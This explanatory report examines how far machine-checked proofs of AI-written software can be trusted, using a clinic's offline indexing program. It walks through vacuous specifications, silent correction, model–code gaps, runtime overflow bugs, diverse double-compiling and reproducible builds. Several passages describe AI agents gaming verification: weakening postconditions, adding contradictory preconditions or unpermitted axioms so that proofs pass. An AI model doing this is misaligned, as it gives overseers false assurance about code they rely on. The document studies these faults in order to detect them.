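The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Spread evenly over 239 entry points, that would be about 750,000 lines each, more than seven times as long as the whole CompCert proof. Long proofs are less work for a machine than for a person, and much of the text may be repetitive, but a proof of this size still takes computing time to write and check. РБК-Украина doesn't give the cost or the number of entry points Claude attempted, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 239 successes. Anthropic expects better models and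 the reuse of earlier proofs to make the work considerably cheaper.

Anthropic notes that each proof holds only for the property, inputs and assumptions written into it. The proofs all cover programs for RISC-V, a processor design that office computers rarely use, and assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The programs must be statically linked, with all their code in one file, and single-threaded, doing only one thing at a time. Go programs normally run several threads at once, so the clinic's program would not qualify even on a RISC-V processor. Work on more common processors has begun. Kraken, a project Lean describes, models the x64 instructions used by most desktop computers, but it too is meant for single-threaded programs.

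Anthropic and Theorem proved the absence of crashes, not of network use. The image package's update check would pass their test because it contacts the publisher without crashing. None of the other results described here proves the absence of network use either. Li and colleagues tested whether functions return correct results, Kamran and colleagues whether a file path is safe, and the seL4 developers whether a kernel behaves correctly and keeps programs apart.

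A proof that a library doesn't crash can still support a proof about connections. An error that lets a program write outside its own memory can sometimes let an attacker take control of it. Someone could send the clinic a scan made to exploit such an error, and the program might then carry out the attacker's instructions and open a connection that appears nowhere in its source code. The worked proof depends on the interface being the program's only way out, which is no longer true if the image library can overwrite the program's instructions.

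The same method could in principle be used to prove directly that a program doesn't use the network. On a RISC-V computer running Linux, a program requests a service from the operating system by putting the service's number in a particular register (a small storage place in the processor) and then executing the `ecall` instruction. The requirement could be that whenever the program reaches `ecall`, the register doesn't hold the number of any network service. In effect, this would put the precondition "false" on every network call at the processor level, so the program couldn't avoid it by using C or assembly code. The proof would also have to cover the paths of the files that the program opens, since Linux uses the same service number to open a file on the internal disk as to open one on another computer.

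## Whether the proved statement is the one that was meant

Suppose the clinic receives its indexing program with a machine-checked proof that it makes no network connection, and the checker accepts the proof. The clinic now knows that a certain theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, which are statements that a proof assumes. To get from that theorem to the program on the office computer, the argument needs five premises:

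1. The theorem expresses what the clinic meant.
2. The mathematical model of the program in the proof matches the program's code.
3. The proof checker works correctly, and so does the language's runtime, the supporting code that every program in the language relies on while it runs.
4. The copy of the program that runs is the copy that the proof is about.
5. The computer and network around the program are as the proof assumes.

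The program makes no connection if all five are true, but it may connect if any is false, even if every step of the proof is correct.

The trusted base is everything the argument assumes is correct without checking. For the clinic, this includes the definition of a network event, the procedures in the interface, the checker, the runtime, the compiler and the processor. Premises 4 and 5 depend largely on how the clinic installs the program and what it connects to the computer. The other three can be false before the agent delivers anything.

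### Theorems that apply to nothing

A theorem can be true and still be worthless. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, an AI model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina produced this statement:

for every natural number *x*, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

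Raising 3 to a natural number (a whole number from 0 upwards) gives 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5, so no *x* meets the condition. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Lean would therefore accept a proof of this statement, although the algebra is wrong. Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because it applies to nothing. When Kimina translated the correct version of the step, it made *x* a real number, so 3ˣ = 5 has a solution at about 1.465.

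The same fault could enter the clinic's theorem. Suppose the image package records the day of its last update check and stores −1 if it has never made one. The verifier has rejected the program because of the update check, so the agent adds a starting condition that the package has never checked for updates. It also declares the stored day to be a natural number, as days usually are:

```
procedure Main(last_check: natural number)
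  requires last_check = -1
{
  if days_since_installation >= 30 { Connect(publisher) }
  for each path in ListScans() { OpenDocument(path) }
}
```

The obligation for the call to Connect is now:

last_check ≥ 0 ∧ last_check = −1 ∧ days_since_installation ≥ 30 ⇒ false

The first two conditions contradict each other because they require a natural number equal to −1. The implication is therefore vacuously true, and the verifier accepts the program even though the theorem covers no runs. But a precondition doesn't stop a nurse from starting the program, which contacts the publisher on day thirty.

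In the earlier proof, the clinic wanted a contradiction at the call to Connect because it showed that no run reaches that call, but a contradiction at the start of Main would falsely imply that no run reaches any code. The clinic's expert can catch this with the `assert false` test that Kamran and colleagues used, by adding the line at the top of Main and checking that the verifier rejects it.

A theorem can also be empty because its requirement forbids nothing. If the agent's definitions leave Net, the set of network events, without any members, then every trace belongs to NoNet and every program complies. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, check specifications for both faults by asking a verifier to prove that the precondition *P* is never true or that the postcondition *Q* is always true:

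*P* ≡ false  or  *Q* ≡ true

These checks don't require knowing what the operator wanted, so they are easy to run on every delivery. But they can't detect a theorem that covers some runs and leaves out the ones that matter. If the agent had written `requires days_since_installation < 30`, the theorem would be true of every run in the first 30 days and would not cover any later run. A reviewer would recognize this as a problem only if they knew that the program was meant to be used for longer.

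### Silent correction

An agent can write such a condition without intending to deceive. Cornish and colleagues call Kimina's error "silent correction", where a false statement in ordinary language becomes a true statement in logic. They call the reverse "error induction", where a true statement becomes a false one. Error induction would waste the clinic's time, because nobody could prove the resulting theorem. Silent correction is more dangerous because it can hide the fault that the clinic hoped to find. If the program contains an update check, "this program never connects" is false, and a faithful translation of it has no proof. A translation that corrects the statement can be proved, and the clinic would not learn about the update check.

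To measure this, Cornish and colleagues introduced errors into correct reasoning steps and had eight AI systems translate both versions. A prover then searched for a proof or a refutation of each translation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, they counted that as a silent correction. The method needs no answer key from experts, but it misses translations that change a statement's meaning without changing whether it is true. All four systems trained specifically to translate into Lean silently corrected many errors, and the ones best at translating correct steps did so most often. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so significantly less often.

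*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that translates students' proofs. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the system corrected a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix operation, even though it was instructed to keep the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

Training may make this problem worse. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. In Danial and Khan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 replaced a postcondition it could not prove with the simplest one available.

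### How often AI gets the statement wrong

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 400 statements from graduate mathematics texts into Lean, without proving them. Lean compiled 89.5% of the translations, so they were well formed. Only 60.5% counted as faithful, which meant that they compiled and that two AI judges both gave them at least 9 out of 10.

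A revised version of the study, with 227 statements, produced nearly the same result: 87.2% of the translations compiled and 57.7% counted as faithful. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority of reviewers confirmed a translation error in 54 of them, so most of the gap between the two rates reflects actual translation errors.

One of the statements was that any nonempty set of matrices containing all products and inverses of its members must contain the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library assigns them the inverse 0 by convention. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions of the agent's translation but lacks the identity matrix. This makes the translation false, although the original is true of the matrices its author had in mind. Three human reviewers gave the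 translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even specialists can disagree about such a fault. The clinic's theorem could have a similar fault if the OnDisk test returned "true" for any path it didn't recognise.

Lean's error messages helped the agent write translations that compiled, but many of the additional ones had the wrong meaning. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With error messages, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. With error messages, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take more steps, so the repeated attempts may not have caused the lower rate. Still, if an agent needed twenty attempts to get Lean to accept the clinic's theorem, somebody should read it with particular care.

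Newer models do much better on this test. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations. They attributed only 4 rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. This is encouraging, but nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

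Two studies of program specifications are closer to the clinic's case. Both used Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and had six models write a formal specification for each. They ran the specifications on the official tests and on inputs that contestants had invented to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. The other three, all open models, did so for 21.5% to 25.5%.

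The researchers illustrate the typical faults with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification accepts unsorted lists. Another requires only that the number appear at the reported position, so a program that returns the third occurrence passes. Others are too strict and reject the answer "not found" or lists with repeated numbers.

A model that can write a program can't necessarily write its specification. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write ordinary Python solutions to 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but failed a test.

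Wang and colleagues used five models to produce 13,716 files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. Of the files that the verifier Verus accepted, only 42.3% came through three further checks on the specification without a flag. The checks covered vacuity, agreement with sample inputs and outputs, and logical equivalence to a reference specification. The flagged files are not all faulty, because a non-equivalence flag may only mean that Verus failed to find a proof. But the sample inputs and outputs alone ruled out 23.6% of the accepted files.

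One accepted specification was for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection of lists. It required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and satisfy the specification. The clinic has to worry about this kind of omission because every stated requirement is correct and the fault is that one is missing.

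Reference specifications can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious-looking references out of their 762 and marked 36 as probably defective. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen publishes with proofs. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so this is one party's account. If that account is correct, code proved to match the specification would contain the wrong constant.

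The clinic's requirement is much shorter than the specifications in these studies. It needs a precondition for each of seven procedures and a list of network events, and an expert could read all of that in an hour. The studies' error rates therefore probably overstate the clinic's risk, as long as somebody reads the requirement.

### Trying the statement on programs that break the rule

Agarwal and colleagues tested each specification with wrong answers as well as right ones. This made a large difference: with only the tests that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. The clinic's expert can do the same with a few very small programs. The expert keeps the agent's definitions and starting conditions, replaces the body of Main with each program in turn, and runs the verifier:

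| Test program | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Opens a socket that stays within the machine | Rejected |
| Looks up a network name | Rejected |
| Opens a file on another computer | Rejected |
| Asks the mail program to send a message | Rejected |
| Connects to a server on day thirty | Rejected |
| Reads a scan and writes to the index folder | Accepted |

If the agent has written contradictory starting conditions, the verifier will accept all six programs. If it has assumed that fewer than thirty days have passed, the verifier will accept the fifth program. If it has left name lookups out of the interface, the second won't compile, and the expert will have to check whether the real program could make a lookup some other way. The test takes a few minutes, but it exposes only omissions that somebody thought to include in the table.

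Someone also has to decide what belongs in the table. In Astrogator, the Ansible system built by Councilman and colleagues, the user makes that decision by confirming a short formal statement instead of reading the code. Some of the faults in the AI-written code would have been very hard for a non-programmer to see. One program had to replace the line for a certain setting, say `key`, in a settings file. It searched for any line starting with those letters, so it could also have overwritten the line for `keys`.

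For the clinic, such a statement would have to include the starting conditions. A staff member who read "this holds only if fewer than thirty days have passed since installation" would probably ask why. But a reader can't easily spot an omission, and someone who has never heard of name lookups won't notice if the statement leaves them out.

Comparing independent translations can find some of these omissions. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes conformance, whether the program satisfies a formal version of the request, from fidelity, whether that version means what the request means. Tools can decide conformance but not fidelity. However, two AI models can each write a formal version without seeing the program or each other's work, and software can then search for the simplest behaviour that one version allows and the other forbids. The user is asked whether that behaviour should be allowed.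 If one model counted name lookups as network events and the other did not, the clinic would be asked, "The program looks up the address of a server and does nothing else. Is that allowed?"

The software also searches for requirements that contradict each other. In one example, a shop offered free shipping on orders of $50 or more and required that adding an item never lower the total. A basket worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while one worth $50.00 costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Three language models wrote programs for this shop, and each program passed its model's own tests, which numbered between 134 and 745.

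On four hardware designs, Shashank found that trusting checks written by AI would have certified 23% of the requirements that the designs violated. His method certified none of them. On ten programming tasks, trusting the models' own tests certified all 33 violations, while his method certified 3. The tasks contained deliberate contradictions like the one in the shop, so the 33 violations don't indicate how often ordinary programs go wrong. The study is a preprint, and its only author tested his own method.

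All three violations that the method missed came from one task, in which both formal versions and all three programs were based on the same interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. Similarly, if two models both excluded sockets within the machine from the definition of a network connection, the method would not flag the exclusion. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving both models its five detailed clauses instead of its original sentence.

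### When the model and the code differ

A proof is about a mathematical model of the program. Call the program *S* and the model *M*. The proof establishes that Traces(*M*) ⊆ NoNet, and the clinic wants to know that Traces(*S*) ⊆ NoNet. It can draw that conclusion if the model includes everything the program can do:

Traces(*S*) ⊆ Traces(*M*) ⊆ NoNet

The model may include runs that the real program never performs. These can cause false alarms, but they can't hide a connection. Leaving out a run that the program can perform is dangerous, because the proof doesn't cover that run.

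In the earlier worked proof, the verifier read the program's own code, so the agent could not misdescribe it. But an agent may read a program in one language and write a model of it in another. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well AI writes such models in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies use TLA+ to check critical systems.

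SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes the problem that led to its benchmark. The researchers had asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers using a published method called Raft. The model passed the syntax check and ran without errors, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with how Etcd works.

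SysMoBench covers eleven systems. To measure conformance, the researchers record the real system while it runs and split the recording into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. They then check whether the formal model allows each step. This tests the inclusion that the clinic needs, Traces(*S*) ⊆ Traces(*M*), on a sample of runs. Leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax, but only about 46% on conformance and 41% on whether the formal model kept the system's essential properties.

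Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a program that helps servers coordinate, left out behavior that occurs in every round of a real leader election. When a server receives a message from a later round, it first updates its own round number and then processes the message. Claude Sonnet merged the two steps into one condition, so its model rejected every such message. A proof about the model would not have covered any run in which a server processes one.

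An agent could make the same mistake with the clinic's image package. A typical image reader opens a file and returns the picture, so the agent might model only those steps and leave out the update check. A checker would then accept a correct proof that the model never connects.

These scores are for language models working without tools. SIGOPS reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the real code, are already good at this work. It also reports that the team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and for the essential properties. But a full score means only that the model agrees with the recorded runs. In one test, the recorded runs never used a certain locking function, so there was nothing to compare that part of the model with. Similarly, a two-week recording of the clinic's program would contain no update check.

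Mechanical translation is a better safeguard. The translator is an ordinary program with a fixed rule for each kind of instruction, such as an assignment, a condition or a loop. If its developers prove that each rule preserves the meaning of the instruction, the translation of any program is correct too, because every program is built from those instructions. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that correcting an error in a rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas finding an AI's mistake in one model establishes nothing certain about the next.

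Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project of this kind. A tool called Aeneas converts Rust code from Microsoft's cryptographic library into a Lean model. The researchers write the published standard as a formal specification and prove that the model agrees with it. The clinic could ask its agent to write the indexing program in a language that has such a tool. Proofs about compiled code, like those by Anthropic and Theorem, don't need a model of the programming language or rely on the compiler, but they still depend on models of the processor and of Linux.

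Where no such translator exists, differential testing can catch some errors by running the program and an executable version of the model on the same inputs and comparing the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a low-effort check, and note that it doesn't prove the two equivalent. For the clinic, the test would have to compare network events as well as the finished indexes, because the update check leaves the index unchanged. It would also have to include a run with the clock moved forward thirty days.

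### Faults beneath the proof

Even if the theorem and the model are right, the program still runs on top of software that the proof takes for granted. Lean-zip shows what can happen there. It is a version of the widely used compression library zlib, which ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved theorems about. One of the main theorems is that decompression reverses compression:

for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

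On its own, this theorem would be true of a "compression" program that returned every file unchanged. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, since it concerns only data that the library itself has compressed.

The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzing tools for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code for ZIP and gzip files. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known faults in zlib.

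After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. It had found two other faults, one in Lean's runtime and one in an unproved part of lean-zip, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program needs space for *n* bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at 0. If a ZIP file claims that its contents are 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long, the sum is

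24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read a vastly larger amount into that space. Data can spill over into memory used for something else. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a correction was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. It uses the size stated in the header without checking it against the actual file size. A tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved no theorems about the parser.

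The proofs alone don't explain the absence of memory errors. Lean prevents many memory errors in any program written in it, and the unproved parser had none either. A 2011 study that tested C compilers shows the effect of proof more clearly. According to kirancodes.me, it found no bugs in the proved parts of CompCert but did find some in the part that its developers had not proved.

The runtime fault is more worrying for the clinic, because a malicious scan might exploit such an overflow even in a Lean program proved never to call a network procedure. The theorem would still be true of the model, because the model has no overflow.

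An error in the proof checker could be worse still, since the checker might then accept a false theorem. The specialists who examined the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis guarded against this by using several independent checkers. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, describes a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The operator puts the theorem in one file, and the agent puts its proof in another. Comparator then confirms that:

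- the agent has proved the same theorem that the operator wrote;
- the proof uses only axioms that the operator has permitted;
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

Without the rule about axioms, an agent could add the axiom "the image package makes no connection" and prove the rest from it. Comparator assumes that the kernel is correct. If the operator adds a second checker, nanoda, only one of the two has to be correct. Comparator can also prevent the agent from weakening the theorem to get a proof accepted, if someone other than the agent wrote the operator's file. It can't determine whether the theorem in that file is what the clinic meant.

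### What "formally verified" should mean

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and list what the proof relies on. He thinks the label used to do little harm, because a project such as seL4 took years and other researchers examined it closely. Even so, such projects turned out to have bugs. He guesses that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and the same researchers can't examine all of it.

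He also points out that a reported bug is much easier to check than a proof. An auditor can confirm that the image package contacts its publisher by moving the clock forward thirty days and recording the connection. That test needs none of the five premises, whereas a claim that no run ever connects depends on all of them, and an error in any definition may invalidate it.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in the view that verification requires expert help. But their evidence comes mainly from independent work, including the studies by Cornish, Zhang and Agarwal and the SysMoBench results. They agree with the critics that a proof means little if nobody has reviewed the model and the specification, but they consider this an engineering problem that specialists know how to solve. They also think having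 an AI formalise a program is an excellent way to find bugs, and cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and reported 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts.

The two positions are mostly compatible but differ in emphasis. Tolmach and Klaus stress expert review of the model and specification, while Keles wants the parts that need review to be smaller and every claim to come with its limits. Expert review seems hard to avoid for a large system with complicated requirements. The clinic's ban is simple enough that one expert could review the theorem and its definitions, and the staff could confirm a plain-language version.

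Following Keles, the agent should not report that the program "is formally verified to be offline". It could write instead:

- **Proved:** In every run, whatever the date and the scans, the program calls none of the procedures Connect, LookUp, StartProgram and SendRequest, and reads and writes files only on the internal disk.
- **Assumed:** The program can affect the outside world only through the interface. The three file procedures work as described. The verifier, compiler, runtime, operating system and processor work correctly.
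- **Not covered:** Whether the clinic has installed the program that the proof is about, and whether anything else on the computer uses the network.

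## Whether the software that runs is the software that was checked

An audit or a proof applies only to the copy that somebody checked. Suppose the clinic's agent replaces the image package with an older version that has no update check. An auditor reads the source code of the whole program, correctly finds nothing that could connect, and approves it. The installer then downloads the packages from a public server and compiles the program on the clinic's computer, but it uses the latest version of the image package, which nobody audited. That version contains the update check, and thirty days later the program contacts the publisher.

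A running program can be the same copy that somebody checked (identity) without doing what the specification requires (correctness), and the reverse is also possible. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) points out that insecure software remains insecure however faithfully somebody rebuilds it.

The usual way to check whether two files contain the same bytes is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and with a modern formula nobody knows how to construct two different files that have the same hash. The auditor can therefore record the 64-character hash of the file it checked, and the clinic can compute the hash of its own file and compare the two.

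This doesn't work directly when the auditor has read source code, because the computer runs a compiled executable, whose bytes are different. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) says that an executable corresponds to its source code if it always behaves as the source code specifies when the machine running it works correctly. The clinic has to establish that the executable corresponds to the audited source code, and that the file on the office computer is that executable.

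Between the audit and the running program lies the build chain, the compilers, packages and scripts that turn source code into the program that runs. The two can diverge at several steps:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing package versions | The server supplies a newer version than the auditor read |
| Running build scripts | A script downloads or generates code that was not in the audited files |
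| Compiling | The compiler adds something, or its settings select different source files |
| Installing | The installer copies or fetches a different file |
| Updating | A new version replaces the checked one |

### Packages that change after the audit

If a list of packages doesn't give exact versions, building from it can produce a different program each week. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new package, but most of the changes were edits to existing software, and the clinic is ordering a new program. The agents specified a version for 75.0% of the packages they added. The share was 100% in Go, the language of the clinic's program, and 46.9% in C#. A specified version can still be a range, such as "anything below 2.0", which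 allows releases that don't exist yet.

Even a list with exact versions may leave out the packages that other packages bring in. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, had three agents build 300 projects and asked them to list every package with its version. The projects typically listed 3 packages but needed an average of 37. For JavaScript and Java, the count includes all installed packages, whether or not the program used them, so the number that ran may be lower. If a list names only 3 of 37 packages, the installation software may choose the versions of the other 34 when it installs them.

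An audit of one program is also little evidence about a second program built from the same request. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three agents the same 50 tasks in four languages. Agreement between agents on which packages to use was as low as 7%, and a single agent rarely repeated its choices when it started again from scratch. Agents can also change packages while they fix errors. Claude Code's Java projects ran at the first attempt in 18% of tasks and in all of them after repairs, and each repair could have changed the packages. The auditor should therefore start only when the agent has finished.

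Some of the listed packages may not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 19.7% of the packages that language models recommended were invented, with 205,474 different names. Anyone can register such a name and publish code under it. An auditor might find nothing under the name and dismiss it as a harmless mistake, and the installer might later fetch a stranger's code. An agent that installs its packages while it works should notice that one is missing, so the rate in finished programs is probably much lower.

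Public source code can also differ from the released package, as it did with the fake Go database package. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps people check compiled software against its source, describes VCAligner, a tool that matches released Python packages to the state of the public source code they came from. For 15% of 2,984 popular packages, the version label alone was not enough to find the match. Some releases also contained files that were missing from the public source or had different contents there.

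The clinic's fourth clause prevents most of these problems by requiring the agent to deliver every file and forbidding network events during installation. The clinic could strengthen it by having the auditor record the hash of every delivered file and the installer stop if any hash differs.

### What a compiler can add

Even when the packages are fixed, the compiler can add behaviour that the source code does not contain. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this point in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The compiler was itself compiled, so even its own source code may show nothing unusual. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson demonstrated the attack on another group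 at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the danger earlier, in a security review of the Multics operating system.

If the clinic's compiler added a network call, neither Capslock nor a human reader would find it, because both examine source code. A proof about the source code would not cover it. Recording the program's system calls would reveal the network call only if it happened during the recording. Recompiling the program with the same compiler wouldn't help.

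### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to detect such additions. Henry Spencer proposed the basic idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked out its assumptions and demonstrated it.

Let *A* be the executable of the compiler under test, *s* the source code that supposedly produced it, and *T* a second compiler, ideally from unrelated developers. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the file that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is:

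1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that c(*s*, *A*) = *A*. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself, which an altered compiler may also be able to do.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*₁. Call the result *B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁).
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

*A* and *B*₁ normally contain different bytes, because different compilers produced them. But if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, both are translations of the same source code, so they should produce the same output when given *s* as input. *A* produces a copy of itself, so *B*₁ should produce a copy of *A* too, which means that *B*₂ = *A*. Nobody runs *A* while producing *B*₂, so *A* can't influence the result. If *A* contains something that *s* does not, *B*₂ will lack it and the comparison will fail.

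The argument depends on four assumptions:

- *T*, the comparison program and the computers they run on do not add the same thing that *A* might contain. *T* may have faults, or even be malicious, if this doesn't affect the result.
- *T* gives every language feature in *s* the meaning that *s* relies on.
- The settings, libraries and other inputs that affect the output are the same when *B*₁ compiles *s* as when *A* does.
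- The compiler that *s* describes is deterministic, so it always produces the same output from the same input.

A mismatch means that *A* contains something *s* does not show or that one of the assumptions is false. The cause may be harmless, such as a compilation time stored in the file, so somebody has to investigate. A match shows that *A* corresponds to *s*, but somebody still has to audit *s* because it may contain malicious code.

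Wheeler suggests several ways to support the assumption about *T*. *T* could be a completely separate product, or one much older than *A*, preferably from the original disks rather than a recent download. It could also run on a different processor and operating system. An attacker would then have had to tamper with several unrelated products, perhaps before one of them existed.

Often a different compiler, the parent, is supposed to have produced *A*. Wheeler's dissertation covers this case by compiling the parent's source code *s*ₚ with *T*, and then compiling *s* with the result:

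c(*s*, c(*s*ₚ, *T*)) = *A*

The dissertation gives a formal proof of the method and applies it to four compilers. One is GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and another is a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

Wheeler proposes that widely trusted organisations check new compilers and publish their hashes, so that the clinic does not have to do this itself. The clinic, or whoever compiles its program, would only have to compare its compiler's hash with the published one. For a single clinic, an unexpected package version seems a far more likely problem than a tampered compiler, so it should pin its package versions first.

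Proofs about compiled code, like those by Anthropic and Theorem, remove the need to trust the compiler. Another option is to prove the compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did, but Wheeler cites an argument by Goerigk that such a proof must also cover the compiler's own executable. Either way, the clinic still has to compare hashes to confirm that it has installed the right file.

### Reproducible builds

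The most direct test of whether an ordinary program matches the software that was checked is to build it again. By the standard definition, which Levsen quotes, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit.

The agent would first record the source code, the exact version of every package and compiler, and the build commands. The auditor and a second firm would then each build the program from these inputs on their own computers and compare the hashes of their results with the hash of the delivered file. If all three hashes match, the delivered file contains nothing that these inputs don't produce. If an attacker had tampered with the build on only one computer, the hashes would differ. But if everyone uses the same altered compiler, everyone gets the same altered file and the hashes still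 match, so reproducible builds do not replace diverse double-compiling.

Debian offers the best evidence that this can work on a large scale. A service called reproduce.debian.net takes the packages that Debian distributes and tries to rebuild each one from the record of its original build. Levsen gave these success rates in May 2026:

| Debian version | Packages for ordinary PCs (amd64) | Packages for any processor |
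|---|---|---|
| forky (in preparation) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| trixie (stable release) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The rates for security updates are based on only 15 and 17 failing source packages. Levsen, who helps run the service, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. Five or six similar services exist for Debian, and he would like more people to set one up.

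*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) observed that none of the large Linux distributions required reproducibility. Debian began requiring it in May 2026, when Gevers (2026) announced in *Re: bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The release team can grant exceptions.

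Debian also has a stress test that varies the build conditions. An undated results page from Reproducible Builds gives a reproducibility rate of 95.4% for forky on ordinary PCs. Gevers considers rebuilding distributed packages more relevant to users, because it concerns the files they install.

Most mismatches have mundane causes. Levsen's list of causes repeats "timestamps" six times before naming build paths, the folders where the build took place. In July 2026, Reproducible Builds recorded packages that changed with the time zone or included their own build logs. Debian has a tool that removes timestamps and differences in file order, but *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) points out that other causes remain. Levsen adds that the differences might also include backdoors. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, but an unexplained one could be hiding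 it.

Outside Debian, exact matches can be much rarer. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to Reproducible Builds, only 15.4% of the rebuilds by one tool and 19.1% by another matched the published files exactly. The researchers then wrote rules for ignoring harmless differences. Under these rules, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds with equivalent source code, respectively, counted as equivalent. The rules are useful, but the operator then has to trust them as well. Wheeler warns that showing a difference is harmless is extremely difficult when an attacker may have designed it to look that way.

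Builds can also stop being reproducible. The same July report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an app distributor, had once reproduced exactly. The rebuild succeeded for 83%, and 94% of those still matched, or about 78% overall. Missing packages caused most of the failures. The clinic should keep its own copies of every package and of the compiler, or an auditor may be unable to repeat the build a few years later.

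### Signed build records

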